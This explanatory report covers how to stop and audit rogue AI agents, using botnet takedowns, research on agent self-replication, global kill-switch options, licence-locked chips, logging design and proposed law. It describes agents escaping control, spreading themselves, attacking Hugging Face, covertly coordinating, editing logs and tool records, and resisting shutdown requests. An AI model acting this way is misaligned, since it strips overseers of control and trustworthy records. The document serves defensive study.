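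In mid-2014, the FBI, Europol, Britain's National Crime Agency and other police forces worked with security companies and researchers to fill the computers' lists with false addresses, so that the machines contacted servers the authorities controlled. US court orders let them redirect the backup domains at the same time. Police also seized servers used by the ransomware. Prosecutors charged the alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, who was in Russia and remained free.

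The Justice Department reported in July 2014 that nearly all the active infected computers were out of the criminals' control, but the number of infected computers had fallen by only 31%. About six weeks after the takedown, a new version appeared that used changing domains instead of the peer-to-peer design. It had to infect computers from scratch because the old network never came back.

The peer-to-peer botnet stayed down longer than the centralised one. Two cases can't show that this is typical, but they show that a network without a central server can still have shared dependencies. Every GameOver Zeus computer trusted the addresses its peers sent, and all of them used the same method to generate backup domains. For a group of agents, the shared dependencies might be a message format, an update channel, a wallet used to pay the hosting bills or a site from which new copies download their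 weights.

Both operations also needed preparation. If investigators had cut off only the peer lists, the infected computers would have switched to the backup domains. A responder who finds one way to disrupt a group of agents should therefore check whether they have a fallback before acting.

### Where the comparison fails

In a conventional botnet, the infected computers carry out orders from the people who run it, so cutting off the orders leaves most of the computers harmless. But an agent with its own copy of the model can keep choosing targets and writing programs after losing contact with every other agent. It may also have no update channel that the police could use to remove it.

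Another difference is that police can arrest the criminals behind a botnet, while a group of agents spreading by itself may have no one behind it to arrest. But Emotet and GameOver Zeus came back because people rebuilt them, and agents without such people would have to be able to rebuild themselves.

Agents are easier to stop than a small program like Mirai because their models are large. Mirai, a botnet that spread through cameras and routers in 2016, began by trying 64 common combinations of user name and password, according to the same column. It ran only in a device's memory, so restarting the device removed it, but another infected device could break in again within minutes if the owner hadn't changed the password.

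An agent that carries its own weights has to copy far more data. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a test in which the model file was about 119 gigabytes. Sending that file would take about 13 hours over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second, but less than two minutes between two data-centre machines with a 10-gigabit connection. Slow copying gives defenders more time to catch each copy before it makes another, which can keep regrowth below the rate a group needs to survive.

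The receiving machine must also be able to run the model. A 30-billion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter takes up 15 gigabytes. If hijacked television boxes have two gigabytes of memory each, at least eight would each have to hold part of the model and pass data to one another for every token. If each box is online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all eight are online together only about 66% of the time. Spare boxes would help, but this group is easier to break than eight agents that each have a whole model.

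Fast chips solve these problems for the agents but make the agents easier to find. The chips are expensive and use a lot of power, and their owners tend to notice when somebody else is using them. An operator searching for stolen computing can ask cloud companies about unusual use of such chips, whereas searching for Mirai meant checking every cheap camera on the internet.

### From a 2024 analysis to current experiments

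*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024), published by the research organisation METR, describes a scenario in which agents escape their developer's control or start from stolen or freely available weights. The agents earn money and use it to buy computing power and run more copies of themselves. They spread the copies across many hidden groups of computers to avoid being shut down.

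Clymer and colleagues found no decisive barrier to this. They calculated that agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year by taking over 5% of the fraud in which criminals pose as business contacts by email. Agents could use front companies to pass basic identity checks when buying chips. After talking to specialists, the researchers concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of their computers from the authorities. The argument is about sufficiently capable agents, and the models of 2024 were not that capable.

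In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a test of whether an agent can spread by itself. They identified four abilities that an agent would need: getting resources, copying its weights out of the developer's systems, setting itself up on new computers, and staying there for a long time. They tested five models on 86 tasks. None posed a credible threat of spreading by itself, though the models succeeded at many of the separate steps.

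By 2026, models had carried out the steps in sequence in the laboratory. In the study that Live Science reported, an agent broke into a machine through a flaw in a web program, copied its weights there and started the copy, which could then attack the next machine. Success rates had risen sharply over the previous year. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert, called the result "a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that spreads by itself.

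On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published experiments with cheaper equipment. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the individual steps needed to spread among internet-connected household devices, but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in a simplified test with some security measures removed. Anthropic expects that such agents would spread slowly and rely on poorly protected devices. It also projected that small models could spread on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

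None of the tests shows how long the copies would survive against network companies, police and other criminals who want the same devices. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) that he saw more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in an otherwise interesting paper. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, found it worrying that a worm could find new ways into devices as it spread. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who thinks that the scenario deserves attention but that nobody yet knows how likely it is.

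### Amodei's warning and the replies

Before these experiments, Anthropic's chief executive had made a much larger claim. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents in the Hugging Face attack did little damage because their capabilities were limited, and that a more capable group with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to 12 months (by March to September 2027) such a group could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, and he put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He gave this as a reason to slow the development of AI.

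*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported that experts doubted this was feasible. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told CBS News in *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet's millions of routers come from different makers and run different operating systems, so no single flaw would open them all. This is a good argument against agents taking over the whole internet, but a weaker one against a very large botnet, because Mirai needed only a short list of passwords, and a model that can work out unfamiliar devices might overcome some of the differences between them.

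In the same article, John Thickstun of Cornell University pointed out that the agents would need advanced chips, which are scarce and subject to export controls. He thought they would need human help to get many more. The television boxes in Anthropic's October experiments are an attempt to get around this limit, but a slow one, because each box adds so little computing power.

Agents might also pay for their own machines. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described in Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* how an agent could move to a cloud company's hardware and pay its own bills. The cloud company can still turn the machine off, so Aguirre goes too far when he says "now there's no one to turn you off". But the company may not know which customer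 to cut off, and the agent may have accounts with several other companies.

Critics also dispute what the July attack implies. Misra and the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade blamed OpenAI's poor security rather than any extraordinary ability in the agents. In SC Media's *Trump pushes back on Anthropic CEO's call for an AI slowdown*, Derek Banks of Black Hills Information Security said that agents use known attack methods, only faster and on a larger scale. But speed and scale are what matter for a botnet, so Banks's point is a weak objection to Amodei.

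Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, gave the most convincing reply in the same article. She called taking over the whole internet "a huge leap" but found it credible that poorly controlled agents could run large botnets and do substantial damage. The three million devices in the March operation show that criminals can already gather such a network, but it is still unproven that agents could gather and keep one without criminals' help.

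### Emergency options with global reach

If agents spread around the world and endangered people on a large scale, a government might look for a way to stop them everywhere at once. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three such options that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. The report, written for RAND, a US policy research institute, excludes local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

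| Option | What it would do to the agents | Main side effect | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude | Damage computers and power grids with an electromagnetic pulse | Loss of electricity and communications; risk of nuclear war | None to launch, but other nuclear powers would have to believe the explanation |
| Internet shutdown | Slow their spread and coordination, without ending them | Failure of payments, public safety systems and industrial controls | Network companies and governments in many countries |
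| Counter-AI software | Take their computing power or delete them | The software may itself get out of control | Developers able to build it; no supplier exists yet |

**The electromagnetic pulse** would come from nuclear warheads set off above the atmosphere. An explosion less than 100 km up could produce 50,000 volts per metre on the ground, enough to induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But the strongest part of the pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at high strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the field to a tenth, so data centres might survive better than hospitals. He concludes that the option may not be viable. It is hard to see a case in which it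 would be, because people would lose the electricity and communications they needed to find the remaining agents.

**The internet shutdown** could attack two systems that networks depend on. Networks use the border gateway protocol to find routes to one another. If all the largest network companies withdrew their routes at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States. The domain name system turns names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine of these organisations have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three have theirs in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.

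Shutting down the root servers is therefore the more practical of the two, but it might do little to stop agents. Other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and a program that already knows a numerical address doesn't need a lookup. Computers infected with GameOver Zeus kept lists of their peers' numerical addresses, so without the domain name system they would have lost their backup domains but could still have reached their peers.

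Physically disconnecting the internet is even harder. It has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. But private links and satellites would remain, and so would every agent on an already infected machine. People trying to find those agents would also have to coordinate without the internet.

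**Counter-AI software** could spread through the same machines as the agents and use up the computing power there, or find the agents and delete them. Software that deletes agents might have an advantage over them, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the agents had to take whatever computing power they could find. But it would have to break into computers, adapt to a capable opponent and stay under human control, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements conflict. The agents could also attack any kill switch built into it. He rates counter-AI software as more likely to work than the other two options, but it is speculative and could itself escape human control.

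Vermeer's main conclusion is that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, so governments need to work on prevention and plan in advance with other countries. The botnet cases support his point about planning. Police stopped Emotet and GameOver Zeus through coordinated action against the parts those networks relied on, and most internet users didn't notice.

Governments would also have to agree on who or what was behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a worldwide cyberattack. They learned only in the second round, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Correct attribution proved key to shaping an international response. A country that thinks a rival launched the attack is unlikely to share its server logs with that rival.

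### Chips that need a licence

Another approach is to build the stop into the hardware in advance. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, proposes AI chips that work only with a valid operating licence. Axios calls the idea the "proposed ultimate kill switch", although CNAS designed it mainly to enforce export controls.

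Every advanced data-centre chip would contain a protected security module that checks that the chip's basic software is genuine and up to date. Where the rules required a licence, the module would also check that the chip had a current one, and block the chip if it didn't. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licence as a key for that particular chip and renew it periodically.

This is a lease enforced by hardware, so an agent that controlled all the software on the machine still couldn't extend it. A stolen chip could keep running until its current licence expired. The module can't distinguish agents from other programs, so blocking a chip stops everything on it. Before blocking any chips, a regulator also has to find out which ones the agents are using.

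CNAS estimates that leading companies could develop the design in 18 months to four years. Many of the parts already exist. iPhones use similar mechanisms to keep out unauthorised software, and Google uses them to check chips in its data centres. The difficult part is protecting the chip from a well-funded owner who can work on it in a laboratory. CNAS suggests starting with chips that show visible traces of tampering, which inspectors could look for, and later moving to chips that resist tampering.

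Engineers have since proposed putting thousands of small security blocks on each chip, each with its own licence check, so that an attacker can't defeat the lock at a single point. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still lists resistance to well-funded attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari sorts 20 proposed hardware controls by whether they monitor, verify or enforce, and notes that policy proposals rely on such controls even though there has been little engineering study of them.

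Only a few countries would have to cooperate at the factory stage, because the supply chain for the most advanced chips runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. The scheme needs far more cooperation after the chips are sold, because someone has to track who owns each one and the countries that buy them have to let inspectors in.

Smuggling makes such a register incomplete from the start. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington research institute, reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to get more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In May 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to confirm their location periodically by contacting a server. This would help find diverted chips, but it would apply only to exported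 chips and would not by itself stop an agent.

Older chips are a bigger gap. Firmware updates could bring an early form of the licence to some of them, but not if their owners refuse to install it. If the world's computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the lock, chips without it would provide only an eighth of that power after three years. But their number would fall only as they wore out, and a group of agents might need only a few thousand. The television boxes in Anthropic's experiments would never have had the lock.

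The licence system would also be able to shut down much of the world's AI. A fault in the servers that renew licences could stop chips in hospitals and banks, and a government that controlled the keys could use them against a foreign competitor. In a later paper, CNAS (2024) accepts that hardware controls can be desirable or undesirable, and cites the security module in Apple's phones as an example that protects the customer. A buyer in another country may struggle to tell which kind it is getting, particularly if a foreign regulator can refuse to renew the licence.

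Licences could eventually let responders switch off agents running on large numbers of stolen data-centre chips, which no other method can do, but they wouldn't help with an outbreak in the next year or two. Until then, responders dealing with agents on outside machines have roughly the same tools that police used against botnets. They can identify what the copies share, prepare to cut it off together with the fallbacks, and get the owners to clean their machines before somebody infects them again.

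## Keep records that let an outsider audit the system

After an operator stops a group of agents, outsiders such as a customer who lost money, a company the agents broke into or an investigator may need to know what happened. The operator's inventory covers only the system around the time of the stop, while an audit covers its whole history. If no software recorded that history as it happened, investigators can recover only parts of it.

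An auditor needs answers to six questions:

1. **Which agents existed?** Every instance needs an identifier that no other instance ever gets, even if two instances run the same model with the same instructions.
2. **Who started each one?** The entry for a new agent should include the identifier of its parent, meaning the agent, program or person that started it.
3. **What permission did it hold?** A delegation record states who gave the agent a permission, with what limits and until when. With these records an auditor can follow a worker's permission back to a person who had the right to grant it.
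4. **What was it told, and by whom?** The message log has to include everything the agent read as well as its user's orders, because a web page or a note from a peer can also change what an agent does. A task identifier links all the messages about one piece of work, however many agents handle it.
5. **What did it do?** This takes a record of every tool call, with its time, content and result.
6. **Did it stop?** The last entry should give the time, the cause, whoever ordered the stop, and what became of the agent's credentials and background tasks.

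Linked together, these records form a trace.

### One refund in six lines

Suppose Dana, who works in customer support, asks an orchestrator called A1 to settle a complaint about a lost parcel. A1 starts a worker, A2, to handle the refund.

| Time | Agent | At whose request | Task | Permission | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | A1 | Dana | T1 | P1: refunds up to $100, until 13:00 | Receives the order to settle complaint 881 |
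| 12:00:04 | A1 | Dana | T1 | P1 | Starts A2 for task T1.1, gives it permission P2 and tells it to refund order 5512 if the parcel is lost |
| 12:00:31 | A2 | A1 | T1.1 | P2: one refund up to $50, until 12:10 | Asks the courier, which replies that the parcel is lost |
| 12:00:40 | A2 | A1 | T1.1 | P2 | Requests a $40 refund, which the payment service pays with receipt R9 |
| 12:00:42 | A2 | A1 | T1.1 | P2 | Reports receipt R9 to A1 |
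| 12:00:45 | A2 | A1 | T1.1 | P2 withdrawn | Finishes; the launching software confirms that the process has ended |

If the parcel turns up the next day, an auditor can see that Dana authorised the refund, A1 set a sensible condition and A2 checked it. The courier's reply was wrong, so changing either agent would not prevent the next mistake.

Now suppose A2 is one of 12 workers that pay refunds with the same key. The payment service's log entry for the fourth line contains only the time, the shared key, the amount and the order number. Any of the 12 workers could have sent the request, so the auditor doesn't know which one did, who started it or what its instructions were.

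The workers' own logs may show which of them made the payment, if the logs are complete. But the agent an auditor most wants to find may be one whose log is missing or false, and the auditor can then identify it only by ruling out the other 11. Requiring each worker to write its identifier into the request helps only with honest mistakes, because anyone with the shared key can write "A2". A separate credential for each worker would tie the payment to one of them, unless another agent had stolen that credential.

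On the server that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board, many research jobs shared the same credential by design. Agents could leave the first notes without exploiting any flaw, and a log that listed only the account could not have shown which agent wrote which note. OpenAI later removed the shared credential from new jobs, but that alone did not give every agent its own. The agent that founded the later board reasoned that it could browse the rebuilt server without logging in.

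### Logs that agents can't rewrite

An agent with administrator rights on a machine can edit any log stored there. Wijk and colleagues report that many of OpenAI's agents edited the logs they could reach, but this didn't change the transcripts the investigators read, because a different mechanism recorded those. Separate recording was not a complete defence, because about 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that agents had altered, all apparently in small and obvious tests. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read, which is hard to reconcile with the 7% unless the two reports refer to different logs.

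The recorder should run on machines that the agents don't control. It should let agents add records but not change or delete them. Numbering the records makes gaps visible, and an automatic entry every minute lets an auditor tell an idle agent from a broken recorder.

Each record can also include a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the record and the previous fingerprint. If someone changes an old record, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do any of the later ones. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the operator should send the latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals. If the operator does this every minute, an intruder can rewrite only about the last minute of the log without leaving evidence.

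Fingerprints protect a record after the recorder has written it, but they can't show that the record was true. To check that, the auditor has to compare it with a record from the other side of the transaction. Receipt R9 should appear in both A2's log and the payment service's, and an agent would have to falsify both to hide or invent a refund.

### Identifiers that work across organisations

The name A2 identifies the agent within one company, but not to an outsider such as the courier. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes a local identifier, which is unique within one organisation's systems, from a global one, which works anywhere on the internet. If the organisation can match the two, it can confirm to outsiders that the agent exists and belongs to it. A courier that received 10,000 strange requests from A2 would then know which company to contact.

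Chan and colleagues propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that anyone who deals with it can look up the relevant information. They compare this to aircraft identifiers, which lead to information about a particular Boeing 747 and about others of its type. They think identifiers are most justified where an AI system can have a large effect, for example when it makes payments or contacts people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) calls the attached information an "agent card". The identifiers it describes would link an action to the agent, its user, its developers and the company that deployed it.

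A worker that exists for 41 seconds, as A2 did, needs an identifier as much as its orchestrator does. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that an agent's identity must be more than a key or password and must stay unique even when someone clones the agent. Each worker would get its own identifier and a verifiable link to its parent, for instance through a digitally signed statement.

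*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper that Chan also led, adds that identifiers could help when agents have to be stopped. A service could use them to act against only the agents causing harm, much as an operating system can limit one program by its process number. Services that deal only with agents could refuse any agent without an identifier. This is harder for a website that also serves ordinary programs, because those have no such identifiers and an agent could pass for one by omitting its own.

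The paper also warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. Someone running agents on hijacked machines would have no reason to give them genuine identifiers. Identifiers are therefore most useful for auditing operators who cooperate, or whom a customer or regulator can compel to.

### What developers disclose

Public documents are often all an outsider has before an investigation begins. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first public database of AI agents in use, found that developers generally published plenty about their agents' capabilities and intended uses, but little about safety and risk management.

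Staufer and colleagues started the newer edition because even basic questions, such as which fields people use agents in, still had no clear answers. For each product, the index covers legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. The entries on autonomy and control are the most relevant to someone planning how to stop an agent.

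An index of this kind describes products, so it can help an auditor find out what an agent was supposed to do, but not what one agent did at a given time. To learn what it did, the auditor needs to know which records its operator keeps, for how long, and who can request them. Companies could publish this information without revealing anything about their customers.

### Privacy and cost

Full records put the people in them at risk. Dana's name is in the trace, and the messages behind it might contain a customer's address or medical details. A global identifier could also let separate companies work out that the same person's agent had visited all of them. A message log that contains working passwords is also a target for intruders.

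The operator can reduce these risks and still allow an audit. A2 could show the courier one identifier and the payment service another. Only the operator could connect the two, and it would do so for an auditor with a good reason. The recorder should remove passwords before it stores a message. The operator can also keep the trace for years but delete the full messages sooner, unless an incident occurs.

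Deleting records too soon is also a danger, though. OpenAI found that agents first wrote a file to its package server on 20 April, 90 days before the alert on 19 July. If the company had deleted the server's logs after 30 days, the first two months of that period would have been missing by the time of the alert. Keeping fingerprints of deleted messages helps only if somebody else still has a copy of the messages, because a fingerprint can confirm that a text is genuine but can't restore it.

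The other objection is cost. Text takes up little space. At four bytes per token, 1,300 transcripts of five million tokens each come to 26 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Storage does become a problem for a company that records everything, as OpenAI's search through 50 petabytes of data suggests. Reading the transcripts is expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of model time on about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each, although this included repeated passes and other analysis. A trace lowers the cost of reading because an auditor can use it to pick out the few transcripts that matter.

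### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the best public example of an outside audit of a large group of agents. Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke to nine researchers there in some depth, and published their report on 26 August 2026. OpenAI didn't pay them but gave them free model time.

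The investigators worked from two sets of data. The first was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files that the agents had split up to get around a length limit, so the investigators reduced the entries to just over 70,000 separate messages and files. Counting the original entries would have overstated the traffic by a factor of about 17. The second set was the roughly 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

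The investigators didn't have most of these transcripts at first. OpenAI gave them about 80 and then another 200, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages from the board at random. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find who wrote only three of those in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the selection covered roughly 30% of the activity.

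OpenAI then searched for every agent in the relevant tests that had used the board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. Wijk and colleagues discovered the altered tool records only once they had this larger set. An auditor who sees only what a company has selected may therefore miss whole types of behaviour, even if the company is trying to help.

Wijk and colleagues repeated the check with 100 new messages. An AI analyst found the exact action that had written the message for 93 of them, the agent probably responsible for six more, and nothing for the last one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because one failure in 100 shows with 95% confidence only that at most about 5% of messages can't be traced to those agents.

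The test would also miss an agent that used only other channels, because the sample came from the main board and OpenAI had found the transcripts by searching for that same board. OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the forbidden messages on the package server went through this board. The investigators thought this estimate plausible but didn't check it carefully. Agents also exchanged some files through outside services.

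### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering the models, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the test itself. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or repair plans, the extent of the break-in, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. The period they agreed to examine also ended before OpenAI's main effort to stop the agents, so the audit couldn't establish whether that effort worked.

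OpenAI also had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, which paraphrases others. Wijk and colleagues say they have noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some editing decisions, though they stand by their findings.

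Most of the transcripts used as evidence lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its container had been reset to an earlier state, and some broke off early. In two of the 100 sampled cases, an agent lost the record of writing its own messages and didn't remember them when it found them later.

The transcripts also had no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock, such as in a web server's reply. In about 139,000 tests of this method, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. But the worst estimate was off by about nine hours, and the tests over-represented periods with many clock readings. Hour-by-hour accounts of the attack are probably sound, but claims about which of two agents acted first may not be.

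AI analysts did most of the reading because there was no practical alternative. If the transcripts averaged only two million tokens, one person reading at normal speed would have needed more than 60 working years. But the analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two data sets. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice the analysts lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had happened.

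Future investigators could reduce this risk by using another company's model for part of the work and comparing the results. They could also add invented events to some of the transcripts and count how many the analysts find, much as an operator can hide test agents in a drill.

The investigators also couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had locked its weights as part of the stop. They could read what the model had done but couldn't test what it would have done if given a solvable task or different instructions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, including escapes from test environments and falsified results.

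A company can meet both needs by keeping one sealed copy of the model that investigators can run on an isolated machine. The copy adds some risk, so it should be on the list of things that could restart the work, and a named person should be responsible for it.

### What OpenAI should have recorded beforehand

Most of the gaps came from missing or badly organised records, and the investigators spent much of their time making up for them.

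| What the investigators lacked | What they did instead | What to record from the start |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the agents involved | Asked for wider searches over three visits | A register of every agent, with its parent, test run and model |
| The author of each message | Searched the transcripts for a sample of 100 | Server logs based on a separate credential for each agent |
| The time of each action | Estimated it from clocks the agents had seen | A time for every action, from a clock the agents can't change |
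| Activity before container resets | Estimated that resets had erased 3–4% of it | A copy of each record on another machine as soon as the action happens |
| The reason many agents ended on 12 July | Inferred an outside cause from the timing | A final entry with the cause and whoever ordered the stop |
| Proof that nobody had edited the board | Looked for successful edits and found none | Regular copies in storage that the server's administrators can't change |

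The last row matters because OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, about a week after agents had obtained administrator credentials for the server. Wijk and colleagues think significant edits are unlikely, but an earlier copy would have let them check.

The register and the separate credentials are probably the most valuable of these, because with them the investigators would have had a nearly complete list of agents on the first day instead of more than two weeks later. Neither requires reading anyone's messages, so they also raise the fewest privacy concerns.

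An operator can test its records before anything goes wrong. Once a month, it could draw 100 actions at random from the logs of the services its agents use, and ask someone from outside the team to trace each one back to an agent, an instruction and a person. Any action the outsider can't trace points to a missing record, and the operator can then fix whatever failed to record it.

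## Settle who may order a stop: law, standards and company rules

Somebody has to decide beforehand who may order a stop. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of one of them, Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The department lifted the controls later that month.

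The department had used an export law because no other law fitted. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has great power over advanced AI but no legal standard for using that power in this way.

Companies that run agents can have the same problem on a smaller scale. They need to settle in advance who may stop which part of a system, on what evidence and how fast, as well as who may restart it and who pays if the stop was a mistake.

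### One system, four owners

Suppose a travel agency runs 40 agents that rebook business trips when airlines cancel flights. One company supplies the model, and another rents the agency the machines the agents run on. One of the agency's customers, a construction firm, lets the agents pay with its company card. One night a fault makes the agents book some trips twice. The four parties could agree on the following rules.

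| Party | What it can stop | Evidence it needs | Who else loses service | Who approves the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction firm | Payments from its own card | One charge it can't explain | Its own travellers | Its finance manager |
| Travel agency | The agents, their schedules and automatic restarts | A reasonable suspicion on the part of whoever is on duty | All the agency's customers | Two managers, once they know the cause |
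| Model company | Single conversations or the agency's whole account | An alert from its own monitoring, or the agency's request | Anything else the agency runs on that account | The model company, after the agency explains the fault |
| Cloud company | Every machine in the agency's account | The agency's request, a court order, or an attack on other customers | Visitors to the agency's website | The cloud company and the agency together |

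The construction firm can act first by blocking the card, because the card is its own and blocking it hurts nobody else. But the agents will keep double-booking for other customers, so the firm also needs a phone number at the agency that somebody answers at night.

The agency can work out how much evidence its night staff should need. Suppose that the fault, if real, wastes $2,000 a minute, and that a needless stop costs $300 a minute in lost commission. If p is the probability that the fault is real, stopping is worthwhile when

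p × 2,000 > (1 − p) × 300

which is true for any p above about 13%. Staff should therefore stop the agents well before they are sure. If airlines refunded most of the double bookings, so that the fault cost only $100 a minute, the threshold would rise to 75%, and it would make sense to investigate first.

One person should be able to order the stop, as with the price agents earlier. The agency needs its two managers' approval only for the restart.

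The agency also has to know what the model company will do without being asked. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for software developers, describes a system that checks agents' actions and can halt a conversation, but only for some types of request. For others it sends an alert if the customer has set one up. Requests through the Chat Completions interface get no such monitoring. After a block, the customer itself has to stop sending out further actions and keep the records. The alert can confirm that OpenAI registered a block, but not that the agent stopped or that anyone reversed its earlier actions. There is no general way to resume a blocked conversation, so the agency would have to restart the bookings from its own records.

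Contracts can settle who pays for a mistake. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava reports that some companies already ask AI vendors for the right to stop their systems. She expects disputes over harm to be hard to resolve, because the parties have to show how the model, the data and the customer's management each contributed. A sensible clause for the four parties would protect from damages anyone who stops the agents in good faith and on the agreed evidence. Without it, the cloud company's staff have a good reason to wait for legal advice before stopping the agents.

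Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has proposed making developers liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Both would then have more reason to stop a harmful agent early.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would put an emergency power to stop AI into law. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

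The bill would apply to an AI system only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also meet three conditions for the bill to apply: it runs the system or a product that contains it, offers it to others as a service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

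Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider whether a stop might disrupt critical infrastructure, and consider milder steps such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The rules are due 90 days after the bill becomes law, but CISA's voluntary standards on how to shut a system down are not due until day 180.

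The department could order a company to act once it had determined that one of these incidents had occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
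- The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second trigger has a threshold for harm, so the others could cover many small events. In the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, even some of the better models occasionally carried on after a stop request. If a model received a million genuine stop requests in a month and interfered with one in 1,000, its developer might have 1,000 incidents to report that month. The department would need to specify in its rules which of these incidents matter.

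A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Such reports are useful for learning from incidents but too slow for stopping them. In July, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's private code less than five days after their first message on the new board.

An order would have to be proportionate, and the department would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would carry it out "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where it could, and confirm it had obeyed. The department would then have to verify this through an audit, data from the system, an inspection or another forensic review. This requirement is one of the bill's strengths, since a company may wrongly believe it has stopped everything.

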